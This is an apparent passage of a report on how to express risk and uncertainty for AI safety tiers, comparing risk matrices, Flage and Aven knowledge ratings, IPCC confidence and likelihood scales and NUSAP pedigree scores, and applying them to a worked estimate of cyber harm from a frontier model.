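When a risk matrix multiplies likelihood and severity ranks, the order of the risks can depend on which end of the scales is numbered 1. Suppose that on five-point scales where 5 is worst, petty fraud ranks 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity, while a data breach ranks 2 and 3. The products are 5 for fraud and 6 for the breach, so the breach looks worse. If the scales are reversed so that 1 is worst, fraud ranks 1 and 5, which still gives 5, and the breach ranks 4 and 3, which gives 12. Low scores now mean high risk, so fraud looks worse, although neither risk has changed.

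Thomas and colleagues also tried widening and narrowing the bands and found that a small change could greatly alter the ranking. In their extreme example of range compression, the top severity band starts at $20 million, so a loss of $20 million counts the same as one of $50 billion, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo oil-well blowout.

The review shows that rankings can depend on arbitrary choices, but not that oil companies made worse decisions as a result. Thomas and colleagues found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, but the critical studies they mention identify conceptual flaws without measuring whether matrices lead to bad decisions.

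### Compared with what?

Matrices remain popular partly because standards recommend them. JPT lists standards from the American Petroleum Institute, the Norwegian standards organisation NORSOK and the International Organization for Standardization. Cox advises people to use matrices with caution and to explain the judgements behind them, but does not call for a ban.

Talbot, who sells software that builds matrices, thinks the discussion a matrix prompts is sometimes more useful than the rating. In Talbot's view, most of the faults appear only when people use a matrix on its own, and people should use one to support their decisions rather than to make them. Talbot also claims that no tool can correctly compare more than a small fraction of random pairs of hazards. That claim is too strong, because anyone with good figures for probability and severity can multiply them and compare the results.

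Krisper would replace matrices with numerical ranges and repeated random draws from them. This is better when the ranges are based on some evidence. But when the numbers are guesses, as many are in the cyber case, a calculation can also give a false impression of precision. A fair comparison is between using a matrix and what people would otherwise do with the same weak evidence, which might be to write a paragraph about it.

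Sutherland and colleagues made a similar comparison in two online experiments with 2,699 people in Britain, describing imaginary flood risks with either a matrix or a short text. In the first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix answered an average of 7.6 of 18 comparison questions correctly, and those who read the text answered 7.2, a difference that could easily be chance. People who saw a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right did slightly better, at 7.75.

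Changing the labels helped far more. Each band in the experiments stood for values about five times higher than the last. When the researchers labelled the bands 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5, the average score rose from 7.6 to 10.4, and people who read plain text improved as well. AI tiers have a similar weakness, since names such as "High" and "Critical" don't show how much worse one tier is than the other.

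These experiments tested how well people read a matrix that someone else has filled in. Most participants did not use risk matrices regularly, and they saw only one or two risks at a time. The experiments did not test whether a group of experts makes better judgements by filling in a matrix together, which is the benefit Talbot cares about most.

The colours in a risk matrix can also bias decisions. The Winton Centre's *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, from the same Cambridge group, reports that people preferred to move a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias.

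### Which criticisms apply to AI tiers

An AI tier determines which safeguards apply, so errors in it matter more than errors in a chart used to start a discussion. Talbot's point that matrices only support decisions is therefore a weak defense of AI tiers.

Range compression affects any scale with bands, including a list of tiers. If the top tier began at $1 billion of added harm a year, it would contain both a system at $1.05 billion and one at $67.9 billion. This boundary would also reward some small reductions in harm over much larger ones. In the cyber case, adding safety filters to public access cuts the added harm from $67.9 billion to $39.3 billion, but the system stays in the top tier. A developer with weak customer vetting could strengthen it, cut the harm from $1.05 billion to $0.32 billion and move down a tier, although the filters would prevent about forty times as much harm.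 People who look at a matrix may be biased towards crossing colour boundaries, and a developer facing tiers has a financial reason to cross them.

Krisper adds that a single band cannot represent an estimate that spans several, a problem that matters particularly for deep uncertainty. System B's probability of a serious cyber incident, 0.01% to 10% a year, covers four of the five bands in the National Risk Register. Its 1% estimate falls on the boundary between two of them, so a tiny revision would change the band.

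Cox's theorems are about combining two scales, so they do not apply to capability thresholds, which form a ladder with only one. A ladder can rank systems correctly by capability but wrongly by risk, because it does not show likelihood or severity. Claude Mythos Preview is near the top of the ladder for cyberattacks, yet in the cyber case it adds only $0.32 billion of harm if just vetted customers can use it. On the same assumptions, a model on a lower rung that failed every simulated attack would add about $100 billion, roughly 300 times as much, if anyone could download its weights. A matrix would at least show the assumed likelihood and severity, so that critics could dispute them.

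### Showing the uncertainty

*On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* (Goerlandt and Reniers, 2016) reviews several ways to show uncertainty on a chart of probability and severity. One, by the engineer Nijs Jan Duijm, draws each risk as a box instead of a point. Lines inside the box mark the expected probability and severity, and its edges mark how far the true values might plausibly be from them. Goerlandt and Reniers point out that Duijm does not make clear what the edges represent. A reader needs to know whether a box has a 90% chance of containing the true values or just shows the highest and lowest guesses.

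An older method plots the probability of exceeding each level of loss and draws several curves to show the analyst's doubts about the probabilities. This works well if the analyst can put numbers on those doubts. Neither a box nor a set of curves shows whether the assumptions behind it are sound, so three engineers could draw a small box around a bad guess.

The risk researcher Terje Aven therefore recommends also rating the strength of the knowledge behind the estimate. In the slides *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, Aven proposes calling a food safe only if the probability of harm is small enough and the knowledge behind that probability is strong enough. A tier based only on the 1% estimate would not account for the strength of that knowledge.

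Roger Flage and Aven published a scheme for this rating in 2009:

| | Strong knowledge (all of these) | Weak knowledge (any one of these) |
|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | Very reasonable | Strong simplifications |
| **Data** | Plentiful and reliable | Missing or unreliable |
| **Experts** | Broad agreement | Lack of agreement |
| **Understanding** | Phenomena well understood, with accurate models | Phenomena poorly understood, with poor models or none |

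Anything in between is rated moderate. A chart can show the rating as the size of a bubble. The scheme would finally separate systems A and B, because only A's developer has much data.

In their 2016 review, Goerlandt and Reniers objected that two assessors could read this wording differently. *Evidence assessment schemes for semi-quantitative risk analyses* (Goerlandt and Reniers, 2017) gives an example in which the assumptions are reasonable and the experts agree, but there are no data and the models predict poorly. One assessor might choose "weak" because two of its conditions apply, while another might choose "moderate" because the evidence is mixed. Flage and Aven had already answered the 2016 objection with a clearer rule. Assessors rate each of the four aspects as strong, moderate or weak, and the lowest rating becomes the overall rating.

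This removes one ambiguity, although people can still disagree about how much data is "plentiful". It also makes 65 of the 81 possible combinations weak, 15 moderate and one strong. Nearly all frontier AI systems would probably be rated weak, in which case the rating would itself suffer from range compression.

Goerlandt and Reniers also object that the rule can lower a rating when an analyst adds evidence. If an analyst has good data, sound assumptions and experts who agree, but no model, the rating is strong. If the analyst then adds a crude model, the rating falls to weak. An AI developer could therefore improve its rating by leaving out its least reliable test, which a regulator would not want.

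A rating of the evidence matters more when it changes the risk category. Goerlandt and Reniers quote a procedure that moves a risk up one category when the knowledge behind it is moderate or weak. Anthropic did something similar when it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of increased uncertainty. If the rule is automatic, two assessors who disagree about the evidence could give the same system different safeguards.

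### A box and a rating for the cyber case

For ransom cyberattacks on large companies, Anterola and colleagues assume 5,000 extra attempts a year, a 60% success rate and a cost of $4 million per success, which comes to $12 billion a year. This estimate is a single point in one cell of a matrix whose bands for success rate and cost each span a factor of ten.

The 95% interval for the success rate is 26% to 88%. The range for the total cost of cybercrime, $100 billion to $1 trillion, changes every dollar figure in proportion. If all of that change goes into the cost of a success, the cost could be anywhere from $0.8 million to $8 million. The point then becomes a box that covers two cells, with these corners:

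lowest: 5,000 × 0.26 × $0.8 million = about $1 billion

highest: 5,000 × 0.88 × $8 million = about $35 billion

Anterola and colleagues' other estimate of the success rate, 8.4%, is outside this box. Extending the box to include it doubles the number of cells it covers to four and lowers the bottom corner to about $0.34 billion. The corners are much less likely than the middle, since both quantities would have to be extreme at once, but the box doesn't show this. The box also leaves out the figure of 5,000 extra attempts, which Anterola and colleagues chose without giving a range.

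The knowledge rating, which draws attention to such choices, is weak overall because three of its four aspects are weak. The assumptions are strong simplifications, because the model treats real companies as no harder to attack than the simulated network and gives defenders no benefit from AI. Surveys support the figure for the total cost of cybercrime, but most of the other inputs have no data behind them. The models are also poor. The 8.4% uses probabilities from a ransomware scenario, although the simulation is about taking over a network. Varying the two stages that matter most in a takeover moves the figure only between about 5% and 12%. An expert panel has given structured estimates for the ransomware scenario, but Anterola and colleagues still want them for the network takeover and for the inputs they chose themselves, so it is unclear how far experts would agree on those.

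That rating applies equally to both main conclusions of the cyber case, although they are not equally fragile:

| | Public access | Vetted customers only |
|---|---|---|
| Added harm per year | $67.9 billion | $0.32 billion |
| Compared with $1 billion | Above | Below |
| Strength of knowledge | Weak | Weak |
| What would reverse the verdict | Overstating AI's effect nearly 14-fold, even at the lowest baseline | Vetting that leaves 5% of the harm from gangs that break into large companies, instead of 0.9% |

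Regulators most need the information in the last row, which neither the box nor the rating supplies. Flage and Aven's approach does include sensitivity, meaning how much the result changes when an assumption changes. A label for an AI tier could combine strength of evidence with sensitivity, such as "weak evidence, but only a very large error would change the tier" for public access and "weak evidence, and a modest error would change the tier" for vetted customers.

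## The IPCC's scales of confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors have attached standard labels to their findings since 2001. They rate how well the evidence supports a finding and, where they can, add a probability. They grade each statement separately, so they can use the same studies to assign "high confidence" to the statement that sea level will keep rising and "low confidence" to the statement that it will rise by two metres this century. Flage and Aven instead grade the knowledge behind an estimate, so every conclusion that depends on the estimate gets the same grade.

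### How authors rate a finding

The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) contains the current rules. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement as low, medium or high.

Author teams use the evidence and agreement to rate their confidence in a finding as very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence rises with both, but the note has no conversion table, and two teams may assign different levels to the same combination. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, teams should report that and give no confidence level. They should reserve "low" and "very low" confidence for matters of major concern, and explain why they are reporting such findings. Confidence is a judgement about how well a finding is supported, so "high confidence"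 does not mean an 80% probability.

Authors use likelihood words only when they can support a probability. There are seven standard terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% to 100% |
| Very likely | 90% to 100% |
| Likely | 66% to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0% to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0% to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0% to 1% |

The likelihood ranges overlap on purpose. "Likely" means at least about 66%, so an event with a 95% chance is both likely and very likely. Authors may also use extra terms such as "extremely likely" for 95% to 100%. If they know enough to give an exact range, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that they give it instead of using one of these terms.

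"About as likely as not" must not be used to express ignorance, because it is a fairly strong claim that rules out probabilities such as 5% and 95%. A developer with no idea whether criminals will get past a new filter cannot claim that much, and under the IPCC's rules would have to report limited evidence and low agreement instead.

The note also has a ladder of six steps, which matches the form of a finding to what authors know about the quantity:

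| Step | What authors know | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| A | The processes are poorly known or nobody can measure them | Evidence and agreement, without a confidence level |
| B | The direction of a change but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| C | An order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| D | A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
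| E | The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood, which requires high or very high confidence |
| F | A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, which require high or very high confidence |

At steps E and F, authors do not have to state the confidence level, so an informed reader can infer from a likelihood word on its own that the evidence is strong.

Whatever the step, the chapter must contain a "traceable account" of how its authors judged the evidence. The note also warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. One remedy it suggests is for each author to write down an estimate before the discussion starts.

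These rules distinguish system A from system B. Given the evidence for its 1% estimate, system A's developer could probably claim step E and write that a serious incident within a year is "exceptionally unlikely". System B's developer could claim step D at best, and would write "between 0.01% and 10% a year (low confidence)".

The IPCC's likelihood terms are too coarse for catastrophic risks. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers everything below 1%, including both the one-in-a-billion risk per flight-hour that US aviation allows and a yearly risk of 0.9%, which would be intolerable for a nuclear plant. An AI regulator who used the scale would need to add terms for probabilities below 1% or require numerical probabilities in that range.

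### Two metres of sea-level rise

The IPCC used the scheme on a case of deep uncertainty in its Sixth Assessment Report, published in 2021. Under very high emissions, it projected with medium confidence a likely rise in global sea level of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, compared with the average for 1995 to 2014. It had low confidence in a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, but said this could not be ruled out because of deep uncertainty about ice-sheet processes.

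Floating ice shelves around Antarctica might break up earlier than expected, and the ice cliffs behind them might then collapse. Scientists can describe these mechanisms and have included them in some models, but they don't know how fast the collapse would go or whether it would happen this century.

The IPCC kept the likely range, which ended at 1.01 metres, and stated the 2-metre figure separately, with the reason for it. The summary for policymakers also drew the higher projection as a dashed line outside the shaded band. Widening the likely range to 2 metres would have presented the worst case as part of a well-supported projection. If the IPCC had left out the higher figure because the evidence was poor, a planner might have taken 1.01 metres as the limit.

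Someone planning a car park with a 20-year life can ignore the dashed line, but someone choosing a site for a nuclear power station probably should not. Neither has to accept a made-up probability for a 2-metre rise, although the power station's planners might well want one.

"Low confidence" is an awkward label because a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that the outcome is improbable. The IPCC had low confidence in the projections that produce the 2-metre figure, but it was quite sure that it could not rule out 2 metres.

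An AI developer could use the same form by reporting a central range for yearly harm, then adding that much greater harm "cannot be ruled out" and naming the mechanism that would cause it. The mechanism is essential because nobody can rule out very much about a new AI system, and a developer that listed every conceivable disaster would tell a regulator nothing. The form also works only for harms that someone has already thought of, as glaciologists had with collapsing ice cliffs.

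### What does "likely, with medium confidence" mean?

The IPCC has never made clear how its confidence and likelihood scales relate. Its guidance before 2010 attached odds to the confidence levels, such as "about 8 out of 10 chance", which made confidence look like a second likelihood scale. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010), the 2010 guidance note was meant to distinguish the two scales better. The note removed the odds but still let authors combine the scales in one sentence.

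Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, interviewed 14 people involved in two IPCC special reports, most of them authors, and found two incompatible views of the scales. A minority treat them as interchangeable, so that "very likely" and "very high confidence" express about the same degree of belief. Most treat a likelihood as the output of a study or model, and confidence as the authors' judgment of the finding. For example, the IPCC states that Arctic sea ice has "very likely" decreased in every month of the year since 1979. The minority would take this to mean that the authors are at least 90% sure, while the majority would take it to mean that an analysis gave a probability of at least 90%, though the authors might still have doubts about the analysis.

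Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, shows that some IPCC likelihoods come from classical confidence intervals and others from Bayesian probabilities. A 90% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 90% of repeated uses. A 90% Bayesian interval has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the model and the starting assumptions.

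The IPCC sometimes merges confidence and likelihood. For warming caused by humans up to 2010–2019, a Bayesian study gave a 90% interval of 0.89 to 1.17°C, and a classical one gave 0.92 to 1.30°C. The IPCC took the smallest range, to a tenth of a degree, that covered these and a third study, which was 0.8 to 1.3°C. It called this range "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%, although the range is wider than any of the 90% intervals it was based on. This caution may be wise, but it uses the likelihood scale to express doubts about the studies, which belong on the confidence scale.

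Using the two scales together can produce a contradiction. The Fifth Assessment Report estimated that if carbon dioxide in the air doubled, the planet's eventual warming was "likely" to be between 1.5 and 4.5°C, with high confidence, and "very unlikely" to be above 6°C, with medium confidence. The evidence about very high values seems to be weaker and to deserve only medium confidence. But "likely" means at least a 66% chance, so the first finding implies at most about a one-third chance of warming above 6°C. Because this follows by arithmetic from a high-confidence finding, it should have high confidence as well, which leaves warming above 6°C with both medium and high confidence.

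### Wider ranges, higher confidence

The philosophers Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill have a neat solution. They attach the confidence level to the probability range instead of the outcome. There is then nothing wrong with these two statements:

- The chance of more than 6°C is between 0% and 10% (medium confidence).
- The chance of more than 6°C is between 0% and 33% (high confidence).

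Evidence that cannot support a narrow range may still support a wider one. Without any new research, authors can therefore choose between a narrow range with lower confidence and a wider range with higher confidence.

The mathematics is an extension of imprecise probability. Instead of one set of probability distributions, authors have a set for each confidence level, and each set contains the ones for lower levels:

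M(low) ⊆ M(medium) ⊆ M(high)

Enlarging the set either widens the probability range or leaves it unchanged. Editors can also use this to check a group of findings for consistency, because the findings are consistent only if some nested family of sets could have produced all of them.

Suppose system B's engineers give three answers for the yearly chance of a serious incident:

| Confidence | Probability of a serious incident |
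|---|---|
| Low | 1% |
| Medium | 0.3% to 3% |
| High | 0.01% to 10% |

If release is worthwhile only below 4%, the medium-confidence range supports release, but the high-confidence range doesn't determine whether to release. The engineers no longer have to choose between a precise figure they don't quite believe and a range too wide to be very useful. A regulator can see that the decision depends on how much confidence it requires, and could require higher confidence when the stakes are higher.

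Nested sets still require somebody to decide where medium confidence ends and high confidence begins. Two teams with the same evidence could draw the ranges differently, and the method cannot show which team is right. Three ranges are also easier to misunderstand than one.

US intelligence agencies deal with the problem by barring analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The IPCC's finding about 6°C would break this rule, which comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203, the agencies' analytic standards. The directive has seven bands of likelihood, and it bases confidence on the quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the topic. Separate sentences probably prevent some confusion, but readers still have no guidance on how to combine the two judgements.

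The directive also defines likelihood terms differently from the IPCC. "Likely" means 55% to 80% in the directive and 66% to 100% on the IPCC's scale. An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" under the directive and "about as likely as not" under the IPCC's scale. An AI regulator will probably employ some people trained in one system and some trained in the other.

### How readers and authors use the words

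Readers don't reliably give the words the meanings the IPCC intends, so defining them once, in a table at the front, is evidently not enough. In the largest test, which covered 24 countries, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public to put numbers on likelihood words in sentences from IPCC reports. Their answers were generally closer to 50% than the official ranges, so they took "very likely" to mean less likely than intended and "very unlikely" to mean more likely. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside each word, people's answers came closer to the official meanings and they distinguished better between the terms.

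Mastrandrea and colleagues note evidence that readers interpret a likelihood word differently depending on how serious they think the consequences are, which is a further difficulty for catastrophic risks. "Unlikely" may therefore suggest one probability for a minor fraud and another for an attack on a hospital.

IPCC authors have trouble as well. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed experts who were working on the Sixth Assessment cycle. There were 346 who opened the survey, though many skipped questions. The researchers asked what range of probabilities best represented each of four combinations of terms, and counted an answer as accurate if it fell within the official range:

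| Combination | Accurate answers |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

These are poor results for the people who write the reports, but the scheme may be more at fault than its users. When confidence was medium instead of high, the experts moved their answers towards 50% and widened them by about 3 percentage points, which is a reasonable response to weaker evidence. The scoring treats this as an error because it assumes that confidence does not affect the likelihood range, but the guidance is unclear on that point. Kause and colleagues see a conflict with Helgeson, Bradley and Hill, who link wider ranges to higher confidence, but the two are compatible if the experts were widening the range until they could believe it.

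Under the note, authors should give no confidence level for findings with limited evidence and low agreement, yet only 12% of the experts declined to give one. People seem to have a strong urge to supply a rating even when their rules are to withhold it. Among the physical scientists, 81% followed the note always or very frequently, compared with about half of the engineers and social scientists.

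Janzwood found similar unevenness in three special reports published in 2018 and 2019. In the report on 1.5°C of warming, one chapter contained 71% of the likelihood terms. That chapter also had 42% of the report's authors with a background in the IPCC's physical-science group, whose members work with models that produce numbers. Several interviewees blamed a lack of time, and some teams left the uncertainty terms until last.

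Janzwood also compared the chapters with the summaries for policymakers. Low-certainty findings were fairly common in the chapters but almost absent from the summaries. Authors left them out because space was short and because they expected governments to ask why they were being told about things the IPCC did not know. The two-metre finding is therefore an exception. An AI developer condensing a long risk report into a tier would face the same pressure to omit low-certainty findings, and would also have a commercial reason to do so.

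### Basing the ratings on systematic reviews

*Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, January 2026) recommends that chapter authors base confidence levels on systematic reviews, which search for and appraise studies by a method fixed in advance. This would make the ratings depend less on the authors' own judgement. The framework covers quantitative studies of policies that governments have already tried. Michael Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 note, is a co-author.

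An earlier version, Miersch and Minx's *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*, borrowed GRADE from medicine, where it is used to judge how certain a body of evidence is. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), written for two IPCC workshops that February, lists the five problems that GRADE assessors usually look for: biased studies, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates and a tendency for some results to go unpublished.

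All five apply to the cyber case. For example, the evidence is indirect because the model attacked a simulated network, while the question is about real companies. It is imprecise because there were only ten runs. A list like this would give a critic something more definite to dispute than the word "limited". But a systematic review needs published studies, and by the time several teams have published on an AI model, its developer has often replaced it.

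The IPCC does not seem to have changed its rules for the Seventh Assessment. Skea and colleagues still cite the 2010 note as the source of the confidence statements. The IPCC (2026) expected the workshops to provide guidance for the assessment's authors, but drafting has gone ahead. A July notice from the IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the first draft on physical science for August to October.

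### International reports on AI

The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence for governments and is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC report. Its January 2025 edition described expert opinion on whether people might lose control of AI within several years. Some experts thought this was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought it was modestly likely but serious enough to deserve attention.

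IPCC authors might have summarized all this as "limited evidence, low agreement". The longer version is better in that it shows what the experts disagree about and how far apart they are. But readers cannot tell what probability the experts meant when they called the outcome "likely", and the experts may not all have meant the same one. Printing a probability range beside the word would help, if the experts had given one.

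In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI, which is also meant to assess the evidence regularly. If the panel and the Bengio report used the same defined terms, governments could at least tell whether their assessments of a risk differed in substance or only in wording.

### The cyber case in IPCC terms

The IPCC's method produces something like this for the cyber case:

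| Finding | Basis | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview can complete the simulated attack | It did so in 6 of 10 runs | Statement of fact |
| Its success rate under the same test conditions is between 26% and 88% | 95% exact interval | Extremely likely |
| Public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year | Most inputs chosen, but a very large margin | Medium confidence |
| Public access would add $10 billion to $100 billion a year | Most inputs chosen | Low confidence |
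| Access for vetted customers only would add less than $1 billion a year | Nobody has measured how well vetting works | Low confidence |
| Yearly harm from biological misuse | No usable values | Limited evidence, no confidence level |

The table separates the solid test result from the uncertain estimate of harm. It also rates the verdicts on public and restricted access differently, although both were "weak" on Flage and Aven's scheme. The estimate for public access, $67.9 billion, is so far above $1 billion that the evidence supports the verdict of "more than $1 billion" better than it supports the estimate itself. Helgeson, Bradley and Hill would expect this, since the verdict is a much less precise claim.

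None of the findings about dollars has a likelihood, because the evidence supports far less than the high confidence that step E requires. A regulator who wanted a probability would have to commission one. The ratings also don't show what could reverse a conclusion. That information belongs in the traceable account, which a regulator in a hurry may not read.

The medium rating is open to dispute. The note does not explain how much credit to give for a large margin, and a stricter team might choose "low" because one group picked most of the inputs. Both ratings are defensible, which is a problem if the safeguards depend on which one a team chooses.

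The same approach would have helped when Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk. A rating of "very low (medium confidence)" would have separated the estimate from the company's doubts about it.

### When there are few people to agree

Agreement is one of the two components of an IPCC confidence rating, and it is much harder to interpret in AI than in climate science. Skea and colleagues report that researchers now publish about as many climate studies each year as the IPCC assessed in its first four cycles combined. By contrast, only a few groups can test an unreleased AI model, and they often need the developer's permission.

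Even when several groups agree, they may have repeated the same mistake. Suppose three teams test a model for a dangerous ability, and each has a 20% chance of missing it. If their methods are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

If they all use the same flawed test, the chance is 20%. In both cases, a report would record high agreement that the model is safe. This worry is realistic because, in Booz Allen's hacking test, any number of teams using the original software might have agreed that 17 of the 18 models could not break in.

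Disagreement between teams can also be misleading. One team may find an ability that another misses because the first used more computing power. The IPCC's scheme would lower the confidence rating, even though the first team's success shows that the model has the ability.

One answer is to report evidence and agreement separately. Some IPCC authors already prefer this, and one told Kause and colleagues, "I do not believe they can be squashed into a single confidence statement." An AI label could show how many groups tested the system, whether they used different methods and whether the developer controlled their access. "Two groups agree, using the same simulation" is more informative than "high agreement". If only the developer has tested the system, the label should show that nobody else has checked, because agreement requires more than one group.

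Who gives the rating also matters. Outside experts and governments review IPCC drafts, authors must respond to every comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments and responses. A developer that grades its own evidence can choose "high confidence" with much less scrutiny, and may have an incentive to do so when a lower grade might delay a launch.

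## NUSAP: scoring how a number was produced

An IPCC traceable account can explain in detail why authors trust a finding, but people usually quote the finding without it. NUSAP is a notation that puts a much shorter account beside the number. The name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz set it out in a 1990 book that includes the chapter *The NUSAP Categories*.

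Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1992), in *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research*, describe a problem in research that informs policy, where data are often sparse and few users of a number know how scientists arrived at it. Scientists usually know how good their own measurements are, but they have no standard way to pass this knowledge on, so outsiders assume that a published number is good. An adviser who puts the chance of a serious accident at one in a million can either list every doubt about that figure, which makes the advice unreadable, or leave the doubts out, which makes it look too certain.

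### One complete statement

Costanza and colleagues rewrite a 1980s forecast that the earth would warm by 1.6 to 4.5°C over 40 years. In NUSAP notation it becomes

3 °C ±50% [0.5] {2, 2, 2}

| Part | What it records | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | The number | 3 |
| Unit | What the number counts | °C of warming |
| Spread | How far the value may vary | ±50% |
| Assessment | An overall grade for reliability, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
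| Pedigree | Scores from 0 to 4 for how scientists produced the number | 2, 2, 2 |

The three pedigree scores rate the model, the data and how widely experts accept the result. The forecast gets 2 for its model because it relied on computer simulation without an established theory, 2 for its data because most were calculated rather than measured, and 2 for medium acceptance. The grade is the total divided by the highest possible total: (2 + 2 + 2) / 12 = 0.5.

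Costanza and colleagues explain the difference between spread and grade with a marksman whose sight is faulty. The shots may land close together and still miss the bullseye. A number can likewise have a small spread and a poor grade, or a large spread and a good one. A thousand runs of an unrealistic hacking test would give a very narrow interval for the success rate, but that rate should still get a low grade if it is used to predict real attacks.

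A Bayesian would express doubt about a probability with a second probability distribution, as in the comparison of two systems at 5%. Costanza and colleagues find such distributions hard to interpret and prefer to state reliability separately. An analyst then does not have to invent a distribution when there is little evidence for one. However, a grade of 0.5 cannot be used to calculate expected harm, because it does not measure how far off the graded number might be.

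### The pedigree matrix

To make scoring less arbitrary, assessors use a table that describes each score in words. Different kinds of information need different columns. PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, gives this one for data on emissions:

| Score | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | Exact measure of the quantity wanted | Controlled experiments, or many direct measurements | Best practice in a well-established field | Checked against independent measurements of the same thing over a long range |
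| **3** | Good measure | Field data, or a few direct measurements | Reliable, common method, or best practice in a young field | Checked against independent measurements of something closely related |
| **2** | Well correlated, but a different quantity | Modelled or indirect data | Acceptable method, with limited agreement on its reliability | Checked against data that are not independent, or over a limited range |
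| **1** | Weakly correlated | Educated guess or rule of thumb | Preliminary method of unknown reliability | Weak and very indirect check |
| **0** | No clear relation | Crude speculation | No visible rigour | No check |

Suppose a developer wants to know how often phishing emails written by its model would fool the public, and sends 2,000 of them to its own staff. The empirical basis is good, since these are direct measurements. The proxy is weaker, because people who work at an AI company may be harder to fool. If nobody has compared the result with records of real phishing, validation scores 0. Sending more emails would not improve the proxy or validation scores.

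### Carrying grades through a calculation

Costanza and colleagues also propose rules for grading a calculated result. A product gets the lowest grade among the numbers multiplied, so expected harm cannot get a better grade than its worst input. A sum gets the average of the grades, weighted by the size of each part. When an analyst subtracts an uncertain number from another of similar size, the rules can cut the grade by half. When two independent estimates agree, the rules can raise the grade by half.

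The subtraction rule would penalize the cyber estimate too heavily. The added harm is the difference between about $568 billion and $500 billion, each uncertain by hundreds of billions, but both figures use the same baseline, so most of that error cancels.

The bonus for agreement can be too generous, as an example in the paper shows. Costanza and colleagues value an acre of Louisiana wetland in two ways. The first adds up benefits such as shrimp and storm protection, which come to about $170 a year, graded 0.6. It then adds $500 for keeping the wetland in existence and available for future use, a figure based on studies of other areas and graded 0.2. The total is about $700, graded 0.3. The second method, based on the solar energy the wetland captures, also gives about $700, graded 0.5. Because the two totals agree, they raise the average grade from 0.4 to 0.6.

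However, the $500 that they graded 0.2 makes up three quarters of the first total. Without it, the methods give $170 and $700. The final grade is higher than either total's grade, but it depends on the two totals matching, and they match only because the calculation includes the $500, its weakest number.

### Finding the inputs that most need work

A model can have hundreds of inputs, and a poor score matters only if the input affects the result. The diagnostic diagram therefore plots each input's strength on one axis and its influence on the other. Strength is the input's pedigree, calculated like the grade above. Analysts get influence from a sensitivity analysis or from the share of the result's variance that the input causes.

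| | Weak pedigree | Strong pedigree |
|---|---|---|
| **Large influence** | Improve this input first | Uncertainty may be real variation that research cannot remove |
| **Small influence** | Ignorance does little harm here | No action needed |

PBL explains that neither axis is enough on its own. A guess that barely affects the result has no immediate consequences. An input with a strong pedigree may have a large spread because the quantity itself varies a lot, as the number of storms in a year does.

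The diagram has a weakness when influence is measured as a share of the variance. Analysts have to give every input a spread to calculate that share, and an input with a poor pedigree may well have a poorly chosen spread. If an overconfident analyst guesses a value and puts ±5% around it, the diagram will show the input as having little influence. Changing every input by the same percentage avoids this problem but ignores that some inputs could be wrong by far more than others.

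### Four case studies and a Dutch agency

In 2005, Jeroen van der Sluijs, Funtowicz, Ravetz and others reported on four case studies in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The cases ranged from a fairly simple calculation of emissions from paint to TIMER, a complex model of the world's energy system. Experts scored the inputs. For example, six experts scored TIMER's gas depletion multiplier, which represents how gas becomes more expensive to extract as reserves run down.

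A sensitivity analysis can identify the inputs that affect the result most, and the pedigree scores showed which of those inputs had little evidence behind them. The researchers could also score assumptions, such as a choice to leave something out of a model. Such an assumption has no spread of values, so a statistical analysis of the inputs would miss it.

PBL recommends showing the experts' scores in a kite diagram, which has an axis for each column of the matrix. The area up to the lowest score any expert gave is green, the area between the lowest and highest scores is amber, and the rest is red. If six experts give validation scores ranging from 1 to 3, the green stops at 1 and the amber at 3 on that axis. A wide amber band means that the experts disagree about the evidence, which an average would not show. One unusually low score can shrink the green area a lot, so a paler green shows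 where it would reach without that score.

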